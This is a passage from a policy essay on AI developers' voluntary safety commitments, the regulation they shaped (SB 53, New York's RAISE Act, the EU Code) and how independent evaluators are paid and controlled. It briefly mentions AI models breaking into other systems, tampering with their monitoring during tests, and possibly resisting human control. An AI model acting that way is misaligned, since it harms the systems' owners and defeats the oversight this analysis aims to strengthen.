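| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |
| Magic | Did not sign | 11% | Not graded |
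| Naver | Did not sign | 10% | Not graded |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Did not sign | None published | D− |
| Mistral | Did not sign | None published | F |

Of the seven other companies that signed the White House commitments, IBM scored 53 per cent and Salesforce 50, while Adobe, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI each scored 37 and Apple 13. The index also gave Alibaba Cloud a D− and DeepSeek an F, though neither had signed the Seoul commitments.

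The companies did worst on the White House commitment to protect model weights from theft. They averaged 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Some may have good security that they prefer not to describe, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each disclosed enough to earn two-thirds of the points. Half the companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. The highest average was 92 per cent, for marking AI-generated sound and images, but it is inflated because companies without models that generate sound or images got the points automatically.

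In the Seoul frameworks, hardly any company promised a process for finding kinds of risk it had not already listed. None scored above 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept, and seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. The frameworks often used phrases such as "may consider" at the points where a company would have to decide whether to stop. Stelling's organisation, SaferAI, had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, but readers can check for favouritism in the published reasons for every score.

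The index graders gave the lowest grades for plans to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, where no company got more than a D+. Anthropic's best grade, a B+, was for sharing information. The French company Mistral told AFP that the method does not suit developers of open models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. A better objection is that the institute campaigns on AI risk and its views affect the scoring. Companies get credit for answering its survey and for endorsing its 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it can be made safe. These are two of the 37 indicators, so they cannot explain the gap between Anthropic and xAI, but neither is evidence that a company keeps its promises.

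All three scorecards rely heavily on what companies publish, so they can underrate a careful company that discloses little and overrate one that writes good rules but ignores them. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without the document of test results it had promised in its framework. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although they noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse. They also gave OpenAI the point for advancing safety research, based on evidence from a period in which its best-known safety team collapsed.

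### OpenAI's 20 per cent

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out within four years how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. The company said that 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then would go to this work.

OpenAI's promise included a number and a period but was still ambiguous. Suppose the company had secured 100 units of computing by July 2023 and gave safety work 20 of them, spread evenly over four years, or five units a year. If OpenAI used 25 units in the first year, safety work would get 20 per cent. If it used 500 units in the fourth year, the same five units would be 1 per cent. OpenAI would have kept its word, but readers who expected a fifth of its computing to go to safety every year would have been badly wrong. Nobody outside the company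 could see how it allocated its computing.

Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups, saying this would help it meet its safety goals. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team had never received anything close to 20 per cent and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests.

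Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. In August, after several senators had asked whether OpenAI would honour the pledge, he wrote that it was committed to giving at least 20 per cent of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". He presented this as the promise of the previous July and gave no other figures. He had some basis for this, because OpenAI had said in the original announcement that it expected many teams to contribute. But it had reserved the computing for controlling superintelligence, whereas "safety efforts" could include filters on the chatbot it already sold.

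Leike's signed account supports Fortune's unnamed sources, and together they make it likely that the team got much less than the announcement had led people to expect. Outsiders can't yet tell whether OpenAI has broken the literal promise, because the four years run until July 2027 and only the company knows what it has counted so far.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's promise was more precise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 sorted models by how dangerous they were and set out safeguards for each level. If a model's abilities exceeded what the existing safeguards could handle, the company would pause training until it had put adequate ones in place.

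Anthropic did apply the policy when it was inconvenient. In May 2025 it could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, so it released the model with the stricter protections that the policy required. Eight days before the release, however, it had made the policy easier to follow by dropping the requirement that those protections stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the model.

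On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed the pledge to pause from its policy. It would now hold back a dangerous model only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not "actually help anyone" and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company's published explanation added that tests often could not establish whether a model was dangerous, that governments had acted more slowly than the company had hoped, and that no company could build the strongest protections alone. Anthropic promised instead to publish regular risk reports, some with outside review, and a list of safety goals.

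Critics reply that a pledge to pause is needed only when rivals are close, because a company with a comfortable lead risks little by waiting. The index's reviewers called the retreat a "moving goalpost" and urged Anthropic to reverse it. Chris Painter of METR told TIME that the change showed that methods for measuring and reducing risk were falling behind the models.

Anthropic's argument about rivals is sound but incomplete, because the company had rivals in 2023 too and still let recruits and legislators rely on the pledge. By October 2024 it had already made the pledge conditional, in a footnote saying that it might lower its safeguards if another developer reached the same danger level without them.

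The policy let Anthropic's board amend it, the board did so, and the company announced the result, so Anthropic did not secretly break its word. But someone who had relied on the pledge was left in much the same position as if Anthropic had broken it, which is the problem of time inconsistency again. The company's delay to pretraining in November shows that it will still sometimes hold back, but it now does so at its own discretion.

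OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute. Stelling and colleagues explain that such changes can spread because several frameworks judge a model's risk relative to what competitors have already released. If one company lowers its safeguards, the next can cite that as a reason to do the same. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that by July the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

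### Promises that developers kept

Developers have kept some of their promises. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, test their models directly. Wang and colleagues gave only these two companies a point for sharing information with government. The two were also the only companies to test their models for every kind of risk listed in the White House commitments. Twelve companies published the frameworks they had promised in Seoul.

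More recently, Anthropic began to keep Amodei's September promise of embedded evaluators by letting METR in. OpenAI said it would match that promise, and Mowshowitz's *AI #197* reports that it has since allowed "at least some form of embedded evaluators". This is a start, but it is unclear how much the evaluators can see.

In most of these cases, someone outside the company would have noticed at once if it had not delivered. An agency, for example, knows whether it has access to a model. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell so readily whether it had provided the 20 per cent.

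### The White House Accord

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is the newest set of promises. The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, along with OpenAI's president. The heads of Microsoft and several other companies attended the ceremony but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Amazon did not sign either, though both it and Microsoft had signed the 2023 commitments. The Accord's full title includes the phrase "joint commitment", but it is unclear how the White House and the companies divided the drafting.

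The text is one page long and asks each company for four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team with the power to check that those controls work and to get problems fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the safeguards.
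4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the controls and receives reports from both sets of checkers.

The Accord's design resembles financial auditing, where a serious problem goes unnoticed only if several people fail. But the Accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no enforcement clause, sets no penalty and gives nobody the authority to declare a breach.

At first it also lacked dates. On 3 December the companies met members of the Super Intelligence Force, the task force Trump set up to oversee AI, and agreed to the milestones below. The wording comes from the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

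| Deadline | What each company is to do | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | Whether it has an auditor, if it names one |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that monitor models and keep them out of systems they should not enter | The announcement, but not whether the controls work |
| 31 January 2027 | Have "minimum internal standards" for those controls in place | Nothing, unless it publishes the standards |
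| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to have" an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Whether the committee met, if the company says so |

These milestones are better than most of the 2023 promises because a company without an auditor on 1 January will have missed a deadline it agreed to. The last milestone is weaker because companies promised only to aim for a committee meeting by the end of January. The statement also does not say how strict the minimum standards must be, so a company could meet every deadline with lax controls. Much then depends on how independent the auditors are from the companies that hire them.

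Congress could impose the consequences that voluntary promises lack. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None has passed. The Accord also refers to the possibility that its measures will one day become law.

### When a broken promise is deception

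American law can already punish some broken promises. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something likely to affect their choices about a product. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. In 2011 it accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises, and Facebook settled by accepting an order governing its future conduct. In 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated that order.

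The strongest case against an AI developer would involve a specific claim to customers. If a company advertised that an outside auditor tests every model before release, sold subscriptions on that basis and then skipped the audit, the FTC could argue that it had misled buyers about something they cared about. A statement like "We take safety seriously" is too vague to prove false. A case over OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge would be hard to make, because few people choose a chatbot based on its developer's research budget, and the promised amount is unclear. A case over Anthropic's dropped pledge would be even harder, because the company announced the change. The case would be stronger if Anthropic had kept advertising the old promise.

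Even in a clear case, the company might face little financial penalty at first, because a first offence usually leads to an order, and large fines follow only if the company violates that order. Members of the public cannot sue under this law, so they depend on the commission's willingness to act. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters in September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, but the investigation does not mean the agency regards any broken safety promise as deceptive.

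Legal liability falls on companies that make definite promises, so their lawyers will advise them to promise less. California's SB 53 could have this effect because it allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published framework. A legislature can prevent this by specifying what the promise must contain.

### What happened in the chemical industry

The chemical industry has been making voluntary safety promises for much longer than AI developers have. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American industry's trade association responded in 1988 with Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental codes that every member had to adopt. In its early years members reported on their own progress. The association did not require outside certification or expel companies that fell short.

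Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). A federal law required factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals whether or not their owners had joined. King and Lenox took these reports from 1987 to 1996, weighted the releases by toxicity, and compared each factory's releases with the amount expected for its size and type of business. They then asked whether members improved faster than non-members.

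The chemical industry as a whole became cleaner, but King and Lenox found no evidence that members of Responsible Care, its self-regulation programme, improved faster than non-members, and some estimates suggested that they improved more slowly. Companies that polluted more for their size and sector were also more likely to join. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because companies can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing what it requires.

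A later study by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, published in 2013 and covering 1988 to 2001, also found that members' plants polluted about 16 per cent more than comparable plants outside the programme. But their companion study found that membership reduced accidents by roughly two-thirds. One plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion can destroy the company's own plant and kill its own workers, while most of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people.

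If the same holds for AI, voluntary promises should work best against failures that hurt the developer, such as an agent that breaks into a customer's network, and worst against harms that fall mainly on outsiders or are too large for the company to pay for. Early Responsible Care, like the Accord, had no sanctions, although the Accord requires an external auditor from the start.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. King and Lenox studied hundreds of companies, whereas only a handful train frontier models, and most of those have signed voluntary commitments, which leaves few non-signatories to compare them with. Wang and colleagues found that the first companies to sign the White House commitments scored 69 per cent on average, against 45 per cent for the second group. But they suspect that the early signatories already worked in ways that suited the commitments, and researchers cannot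 tell from a single round of scores whether signing changed anything. King and Lenox could follow changes over time because the law required every factory to report the same measure. To repeat their study for AI, researchers would need comparable incident counts from every developer, including those that have made no commitments.

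## How developers have shaped the rules now in force

To find out what a frontier model can do, a regulator needs access to the model, enough computing power and expertise to test it, and records of past incidents. Developers control most of these, so they influence the rules even when they are not lobbying.

Access matters most before release, when a model exists only on its developer's computers and the developer decides who may test it, for how long and in which version. Anyone can try the model after release, but a rule meant to keep dangerous models off the market has to be applied before then. Developers also decide how much to disclose about their models. One expert told Wei and colleagues that OpenAI published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, although other companies were still releasing such information.

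Universities could supply independent knowledge, but they lack the computing power for research on large models, so many academics work with the companies. Governments have trouble keeping staff. One think-tank expert expected industry to compete to hire whoever wrote the first AI rules. Another interviewee recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had left for Microsoft, which became the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. Industry also pays for some technical posts in government. A former congressional staffer said that offices with more technical expertise are sometimes less likely to choose the most extreme regulation, perhaps because they understand the technology better or because they have absorbed the industry's view of it.

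Incident records are just as hard to get, as Google's months of silence about its model's break-ins showed.

Dependence on developers also affects whom legislators hear from. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six AI hearings held by a US Senate subcommittee in 2023 and 2024, where the 21 witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. The former staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies like to argue over technical details, and compared this to debating strategy with the military, which knows all the numbers and can always produce more. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists rapid innovation, unequal information and concentrated resources as conditions that make capture more likely, and frontier AI has all three. But a legislature can reduce its dependence by requiring companies to hand over information, as the recent laws try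 to do.

### The race to the top

Some developers claim that their influence does good. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which a leading company pulls its rivals towards better practices. Lawmakers can then require what the leading companies already do.

Safety frameworks are the best example. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, with help from the evaluator now called METR. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, shortly before the Seoul summit. This order fits Amodei's theory, but the British government had also asked the leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023, so Anthropic's rivals may have been copying it, responding to the government, or both.

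As Amodei concedes, though, a careful company at the frontier also speeds up the race. Suppose that five developers each run a 2 per cent risk of causing a disaster with their next model, so the expected number of disasters is 0.1. A careful sixth company enters with a risk of 1 per cent, and its example leads each rival to cut its risk to 1.5 per cent. The expected number falls to 0.085. But if the extra competition also makes the five hurry, returning their risk to 2 per cent, the number rises to 0.11. To offset its own risk, the newcomer has to lower each rival's risk by at least 0.2 percentage points after allowing for the hurry. Nobody has measured either effect, so the argument depends on a judgement about how much rivals copy the newcomer's care and how much they rush.

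Companies can also copy each other in weakening their commitments, as several did with their pledges to pause. A law could prevent this, but only if it specifies what a safety framework must contain as well as requiring companies to have one.

### California's SB 53

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom convened a group of experts to propose a policy for frontier models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Senator Wiener meanwhile introduced SB 53, a narrower bill that would protect whistleblowers and create a public computing cluster. The Senate passed it 37 to 0. In July 2025, after the experts had reported, Wiener added duties for developers to the bill.

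Developers influenced Senator Scott Wiener's bill mainly by having already written the documents that it made compulsory. Wiener's office explained that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had made voluntary commitments to test their models and write safety protocols, and that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments". No developer sponsored the bill, and the California Legislature's analysis names three advocacy groups as its sponsors: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project.

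The signed law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must explain how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, how they test for it and how they protect their model weights. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents and regularly send the office a summary of the risks from using models inside the company.

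Making these reports compulsory mattered because developers were already delaying or skipping voluntary ones. According to *California lawmaker behind SB 1047 reignites push for mandated AI safety reports*, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro months before publishing its safety report, and OpenAI decided not to publish one for GPT-4.1. The law also gave the state a source of incident data, although the data still depends on developers reporting honestly.

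Developers kept control of the frameworks' content. Under SB 53, a company may weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law had been in force for nearly two months when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, and did not prevent the change. SB 53 adopted the form of the 2023 frameworks but did not require a pledge to pause, which had made Anthropic's framework demanding.

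### What California removed

Lawmakers made the most important cuts on 5 September 2025. San Francisco Public Press found that the final version reduced the largest fine from $10 million to $1 million, let companies redact trade secrets from their safety reports, and no longer mentioned outside audits. It also limited the law's whistleblower protections to employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices a danger has less protection.

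After another cut, developers must report stolen code only if someone is physically harmed. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights and used them quietly, the developer would not have to tell California under this clause until someone was injured, when the state could do much less about the theft.

The public had little time to respond. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) shows that the Assembly amended the bill on 5 September, a committee approved it on 11 September, and both houses had passed it by 13 September. At the committee's hearing, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), the chair allowed two witnesses per side two minutes each. Others could give only their name, organisation and position. The process was poor when judged by whether affected outsiders could see the evidence and object before the decision.

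It is not clear who asked for the cuts. In November Wiener told San Francisco Public Press that he could not recall key details of the late changes to the whistleblower clause. Developers had an interest in lower fines and no audits, but lawmakers also had to satisfy a governor who had vetoed a stricter bill the year before. In *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, the Center for AI Safety thought Newsom was more likely to sign SB 53 because it required only transparency and followed his experts' recommendations. If so, the 2024 lobbying against SB 1047 may have weakened SB 53 even without new lobbying.

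Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 did not make developers liable for harm their models cause, so one of the industry's biggest worries had already been settled. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that Wiener ended one of his posts announcing the July amendments with the words "No liability".

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI instead sent Newsom a letter that did not name the bill. The letter asked California to treat developers as compliant if they met federal or European standards, according to *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53*. The signed law goes a little way towards this by letting the state accept an equivalent federal rule on incident reports. Earlier in the year, Google and Meta had been more resistant than Anthropic to compulsory transparency. After Newsom signed the law, OpenAI welcomed it as a step towards harmonised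 rules, and Meta called it a positive step.

The bill added little to what Anthropic in particular was already doing, because the company already published a framework and test results. Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September, three days after lawmakers had removed the audits from it. Support for a bill with audits would have been a better test of the company's motives, because the audits would have imposed a new burden on it.

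### New York's RAISE Act

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York followed it closely, though its RAISE Act had started out stricter. As introduced in early 2025, the bill required a safety plan, yearly outside audits and protection for employees who raised concerns. The legislature dropped the audits and employee protections before passing the bill in June. The June text still prohibited developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

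Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite much of it to resemble California's law. The rewrite removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents and added an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

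Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had criticised the June version for vague definitions and for fines that he thought could hurt smaller companies, though he added that Anthropic had no official position. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the version that Hochul signed, while asking for a federal law. Matching rules suited both companies, since a developer that already complies with SB 53 has little more to do in New York, and such rules also spare the public some confusion. But by copying California's text, New York also adopted the results of bargaining in Sacramento.

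### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union worked in the opposite order, writing the law first. The AI Act already required the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks when the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explained how they could do so. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the Act.

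Independent experts led the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice, and nearly 1,000 participants could comment. The developers also had their own workshops with the experts, which most other participants did not. Signatories must write a framework much like the ones companies had already written, with levels of risk, tests for dangerous capabilities, and safeguards tied to the results. The Code adds a list of risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Signatories must send their framework and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office, so a public body can challenge their reasoning.

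Some risks disappeared from the Code's compulsory list during drafting. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a 2026 study of industry influence by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, says that successive drafts diluted the Code until protections for human rights became optional. The first draft, from November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. Under the final version, companies must consider fundamental rights when they look for further risks, but need not assess discrimination in every case. Automated AI research, which Anthropic's draft bill also left out, lost its separate entry, although the Code still mentions it as a capability to consider.

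The Code is much stricter than SB 53 on stolen model weights, because signatories must report a theft within five days even if nobody is hurt. This weakens any argument that a similar requirement in California would be too burdensome, at least for the companies that signed.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the Code, though Google warned that the Act and the Code could slow down AI in Europe. Meta refused, objecting that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised the rest, including the copyright section. Most leading developers accepted a code with demanding clauses, so their involvement in drafting it does not seem to have made it meaningless.

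| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the framework? | The developer | The developer | The developer, and the AI Office can object |
| When must a developer report a serious incident? | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Must outsiders test the model? | No, but the developer must describe any outside testing | No | Usually, with exceptions |
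| Must the developer hold back a model that it finds too risky? | Only if its own framework says so | Only if its own framework says so | Yes, but it sets its own criteria |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

Google asked the EU early on to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, and the final Act contains an exemption for it, though the most capable open models must still meet the duties on systemic risk. Cédric O, a former French minister who had helped found Mistral, lobbied on its behalf for a provision that would have spared it from the Act's requirements. Mistral is now a signatory to the Code. Google got much of what it asked for and Mistral apparently did not, so a company's request is little evidence by itself that the company shaped the rules.

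### Whether safety arguments can keep binding rules away

Developers can also influence the law by offering safety work as a substitute for it. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies use evaluations and voluntary frameworks to steer governments towards standards the industry controls. They compare this to backburning, in which firefighters burn a strip of land to deprive a larger fire of fuel.

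Their argument is based on two claims that companies make about testing. When presenting their frameworks, companies describe evaluations as rigorous enough to show whether a model has reached a dangerous level, but when responding to proposed laws, they call the science of evaluation "nascent". OpenAI told the US government in 2023 that the government should help this science mature. Amodei wrote during the debate over SB 1047 that the science's immaturity was a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". If governments accept both claims, they will trust the companies' tests for now and postpone binding rules until the tests are better.

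The two claims can be consistent, because a test can be good enough to justify caution within one company but too crude to write into a statute that is hard to change. Yew and Judge do not argue that evaluations are useless or that companies promote them in bad faith. Their evidence shows that developers made the argument, but not that it persuaded anyone to drop a rule.

The laws passed since then only partly support the claim that voluntary frameworks displace legislation. California legislated despite the frameworks, and Wiener used them as his starting point and as a reason companies could not object. But both state laws still let a developer set its own thresholds, which is much of what the companies wanted to keep. OpenAI's request that California accept compliance with federal or European standards is a stronger sign of displacement, because some of the federal arrangements were voluntary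 agreements.

Asking a company what evidence would be enough can help show whether its appeal to immature science is sincere or a delaying tactic. Legislators can return to the question if the company names a test and a date, but a company that says only that more research is needed can keep saying so indefinitely. SB 53 offers a compromise by requiring testing while leaving the method open, but somebody other than the developer has to tighten the method as the science improves.

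### What researchers have found about industry influence

Three studies have tried to describe how industry influences AI policy more widely. They use different evidence and partly disagree.

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. Experts in 15 interviews named agenda-setting, which means deciding which problems and solutions policymakers discuss, as an important channel of influence. One think-tank executive gave voluntary commitments and company frameworks as an example. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews and influence over academics in 10. Most interviewees feared weak regulation or none at all. Only three discussed companies using AI rules against competitors, and one thought barriers to entry hardly mattered when training a model could cost a billion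 dollars. Most interviewees did not believe industry had already captured American AI policy.

The fears about agenda-setting look well founded now, since frameworks did become the basis for law. But the researchers chose their interviewees partly for convenience and invited nobody who was then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They also showed each interviewee a list of ways to exert influence before asking which ones mattered, which may have prompted some answers. Above all, the counts show how many interviews a channel came up in and don't measure how much it changed any policy.

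Birhane and colleagues drew up a list of 27 "mechanisms of capture", applied it to 100 news articles and found 249 instances. Each instance is a reported tactic, such as lobbying, exaggerating what AI can do or breaking an existing law, rather than a captured policy. The most common justification for these tactics, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles. The researchers call the study descriptive and say that it does not measure how much capture occurs.

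The choice of articles also affects how common lobbying appears to be in AI news. Birhane and colleagues say in a summary that all 100 articles came from the periods around four events: the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and the final negotiations over the AI Act. According to the paper's method section, only 75 did, all of them from Reuters. The other 25 came from articles that researchers had shared in a private forum. Lobbying came up in 40 per cent of these and 3 per cent of the Reuters articles. Two people read each article separately. Before discussing their differences, they agreed completely on 21 articles, partly on 44 and not at all on 35, so the results depend heavily on how one defines a tactic.

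In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) counted the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, universities, advocacy groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Only individuals cited fewer than businesses. Universities cited research articles at roughly eight times the rate of businesses.

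This is evidence against one version of the capture theory, in which companies overwhelm officials with technical studies. It is weaker evidence against dependence on developers, because a company's most valuable evidence may be an unpublished test result or its account of an incident, neither of which requires a citation. The business category also includes many firms that build no frontier models. Trade associations, which often represent the same firms, cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, so some companies may leave the detailed argument to them. Public comments also leave out any lobbying done in private meetings.

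### What would show that influence made a law worse

None of these studies establishes that industry influence caused a worse law. Their evidence consists of what experts believed, what journalists reported, and what people submitted as comments. To establish that influence made a law worse, researchers would need to know what the law would have said without it and show that this version would have served the public better. Tran and colleagues note that many of the proposals in their sample have not led to regulation, so there was no outcome to compare for those proposals.

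Other areas of policy show why counting requests is not enough to measure influence. Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, cited by Tran and colleagues, found that agencies left the binding text unchanged in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a public comment. Officials often answer a well-funded group in detail and then reject its request. Even when a rule matches what a company asked for, officials may have reached the same view on their own.

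The deletion of SB 53's audit requirement would make a good test case. A researcher could collect the letters, suggested edits and meeting records from the period between the July hearing and the 5 September amendments to find out who asked for the deletion and when. If a developer sent wording that lawmakers then adopted, and the governor's staff had not asked for the same change, the developer's influence would be the best explanation. If the governor's staff had insisted on the change first, the researcher would have to examine what persuaded them.

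Measuring the effect on safety requires a separate comparison, such as whether developers depart from their frameworks more often where nobody audits them. Comparing California with Europe would be difficult, because the same companies operate in both places and a test done for the AI Office also protects Californians. Comparing Meta, which did not sign the Code, with companies that did would confuse the Code's effect with the effects of Meta's other differences.

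The deadlines for reporting incidents allow a cleaner comparison because, from January, the same developers will have to report many of the same incidents to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days. If officials in New York use the 12 extra days to warn other companies or contain the damage, researchers will be able to estimate the harm done by California's longer deadline.

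## Who pays and controls the outside evaluators

Each company that signed the White House Accord has agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* points out that the Accord does not explain how the auditor should work. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and negotiate the terms. The table lists where a developer can influence its outside evaluators.

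| Point of influence | What the developer can do | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Choose an evaluator known to be lenient | It changes evaluators after a critical report |
| Payment | Pay fees that the evaluator cannot afford to lose | One developer supplies much of the evaluator's income, or the fee is too low to cover real testing |
| Renewal | End the contract or the access | The developer can cancel without giving a reason |
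| Scope | Leave out the riskiest questions | The report covers the finished model but not its training or its use inside the company |
| Access | Withhold raw records or supply a different version of the model | The evaluator relies on summaries |
| Time | Open the model to testing just before release | The evaluator lists tests that it could not finish |
| Publication | Demand approval or redactions | Readers cannot tell what the developer removed, or why |
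| Later careers | Offer jobs to the evaluator's staff | People join the developer soon after assessing it |

Testing time matters because dangerous behaviour may be rare. If a model tampers with its monitoring in 3 per cent of test runs, an evaluator with time for 200 runs will almost certainly see it at least once, but one with time for only 20 runs has a 46 per cent chance.

### The Gujarat experiment

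Strong evidence that these arrangements change what auditors report comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India. They describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors, who were supposed to visit three times a year, measure emissions and send the results to the regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. Auditors and plants told the researchers that, despite these safeguards, an audit report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. That was less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors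 had presumably not taken them.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. In each region, the researchers randomly chose half of the plants for a new system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
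3. An independent technical agency repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate when checked against the repeat visits.

The other plants kept hiring and paying their own auditors. Late in the second year, the agency also made unannounced visits to a sample of these plants, so the researchers could compare reported pollution with actual pollution under both systems. About six months after the last audits, they measured pollution at all the plants.

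Under the old system, 29 per cent of the audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people.

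The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants improved most. Under honest reporting, those plants faced the greatest risk of the harshest penalties, because the regulator reserved them for readings far above the limit.

Duflo and her colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they could not separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and repeat visits. They found non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped on its own. They also warned that the results may not hold in other industries or countries. But Gujarat's old system already had certification and rotation, and neither prevented widespread false reporting while plants chose and paid their auditors. The same objection applies to proposals to license AI evaluators without changing who selects them.

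### What could work for AI

Central payment could work for AI because it does not depend on what an evaluator measures. A levy on developers could fund it. Random assignment is harder because it requires several evaluators competent to assess the same developer, and few organisations have that expertise.

The small number of frontier developers also makes occasional checks less useful. If a central body for AI repeated 20 per cent of assessments, an evaluator that assessed two models a year would be checked only once every two and a half years on average. The body would therefore have to repeat most of the important tests.

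Repeat measurement depends most on having something definite to measure, such as a chemical in a plant's waste water that two laboratories can both test. Two AI evaluators can likewise check whether a model answers a fixed list of dangerous requests, as long as they get the same version with the same safeguards. But no standard test can establish whether a model would resist human control, and competent evaluators may honestly disagree about it. Paying them for agreement could reward them for copying each other.

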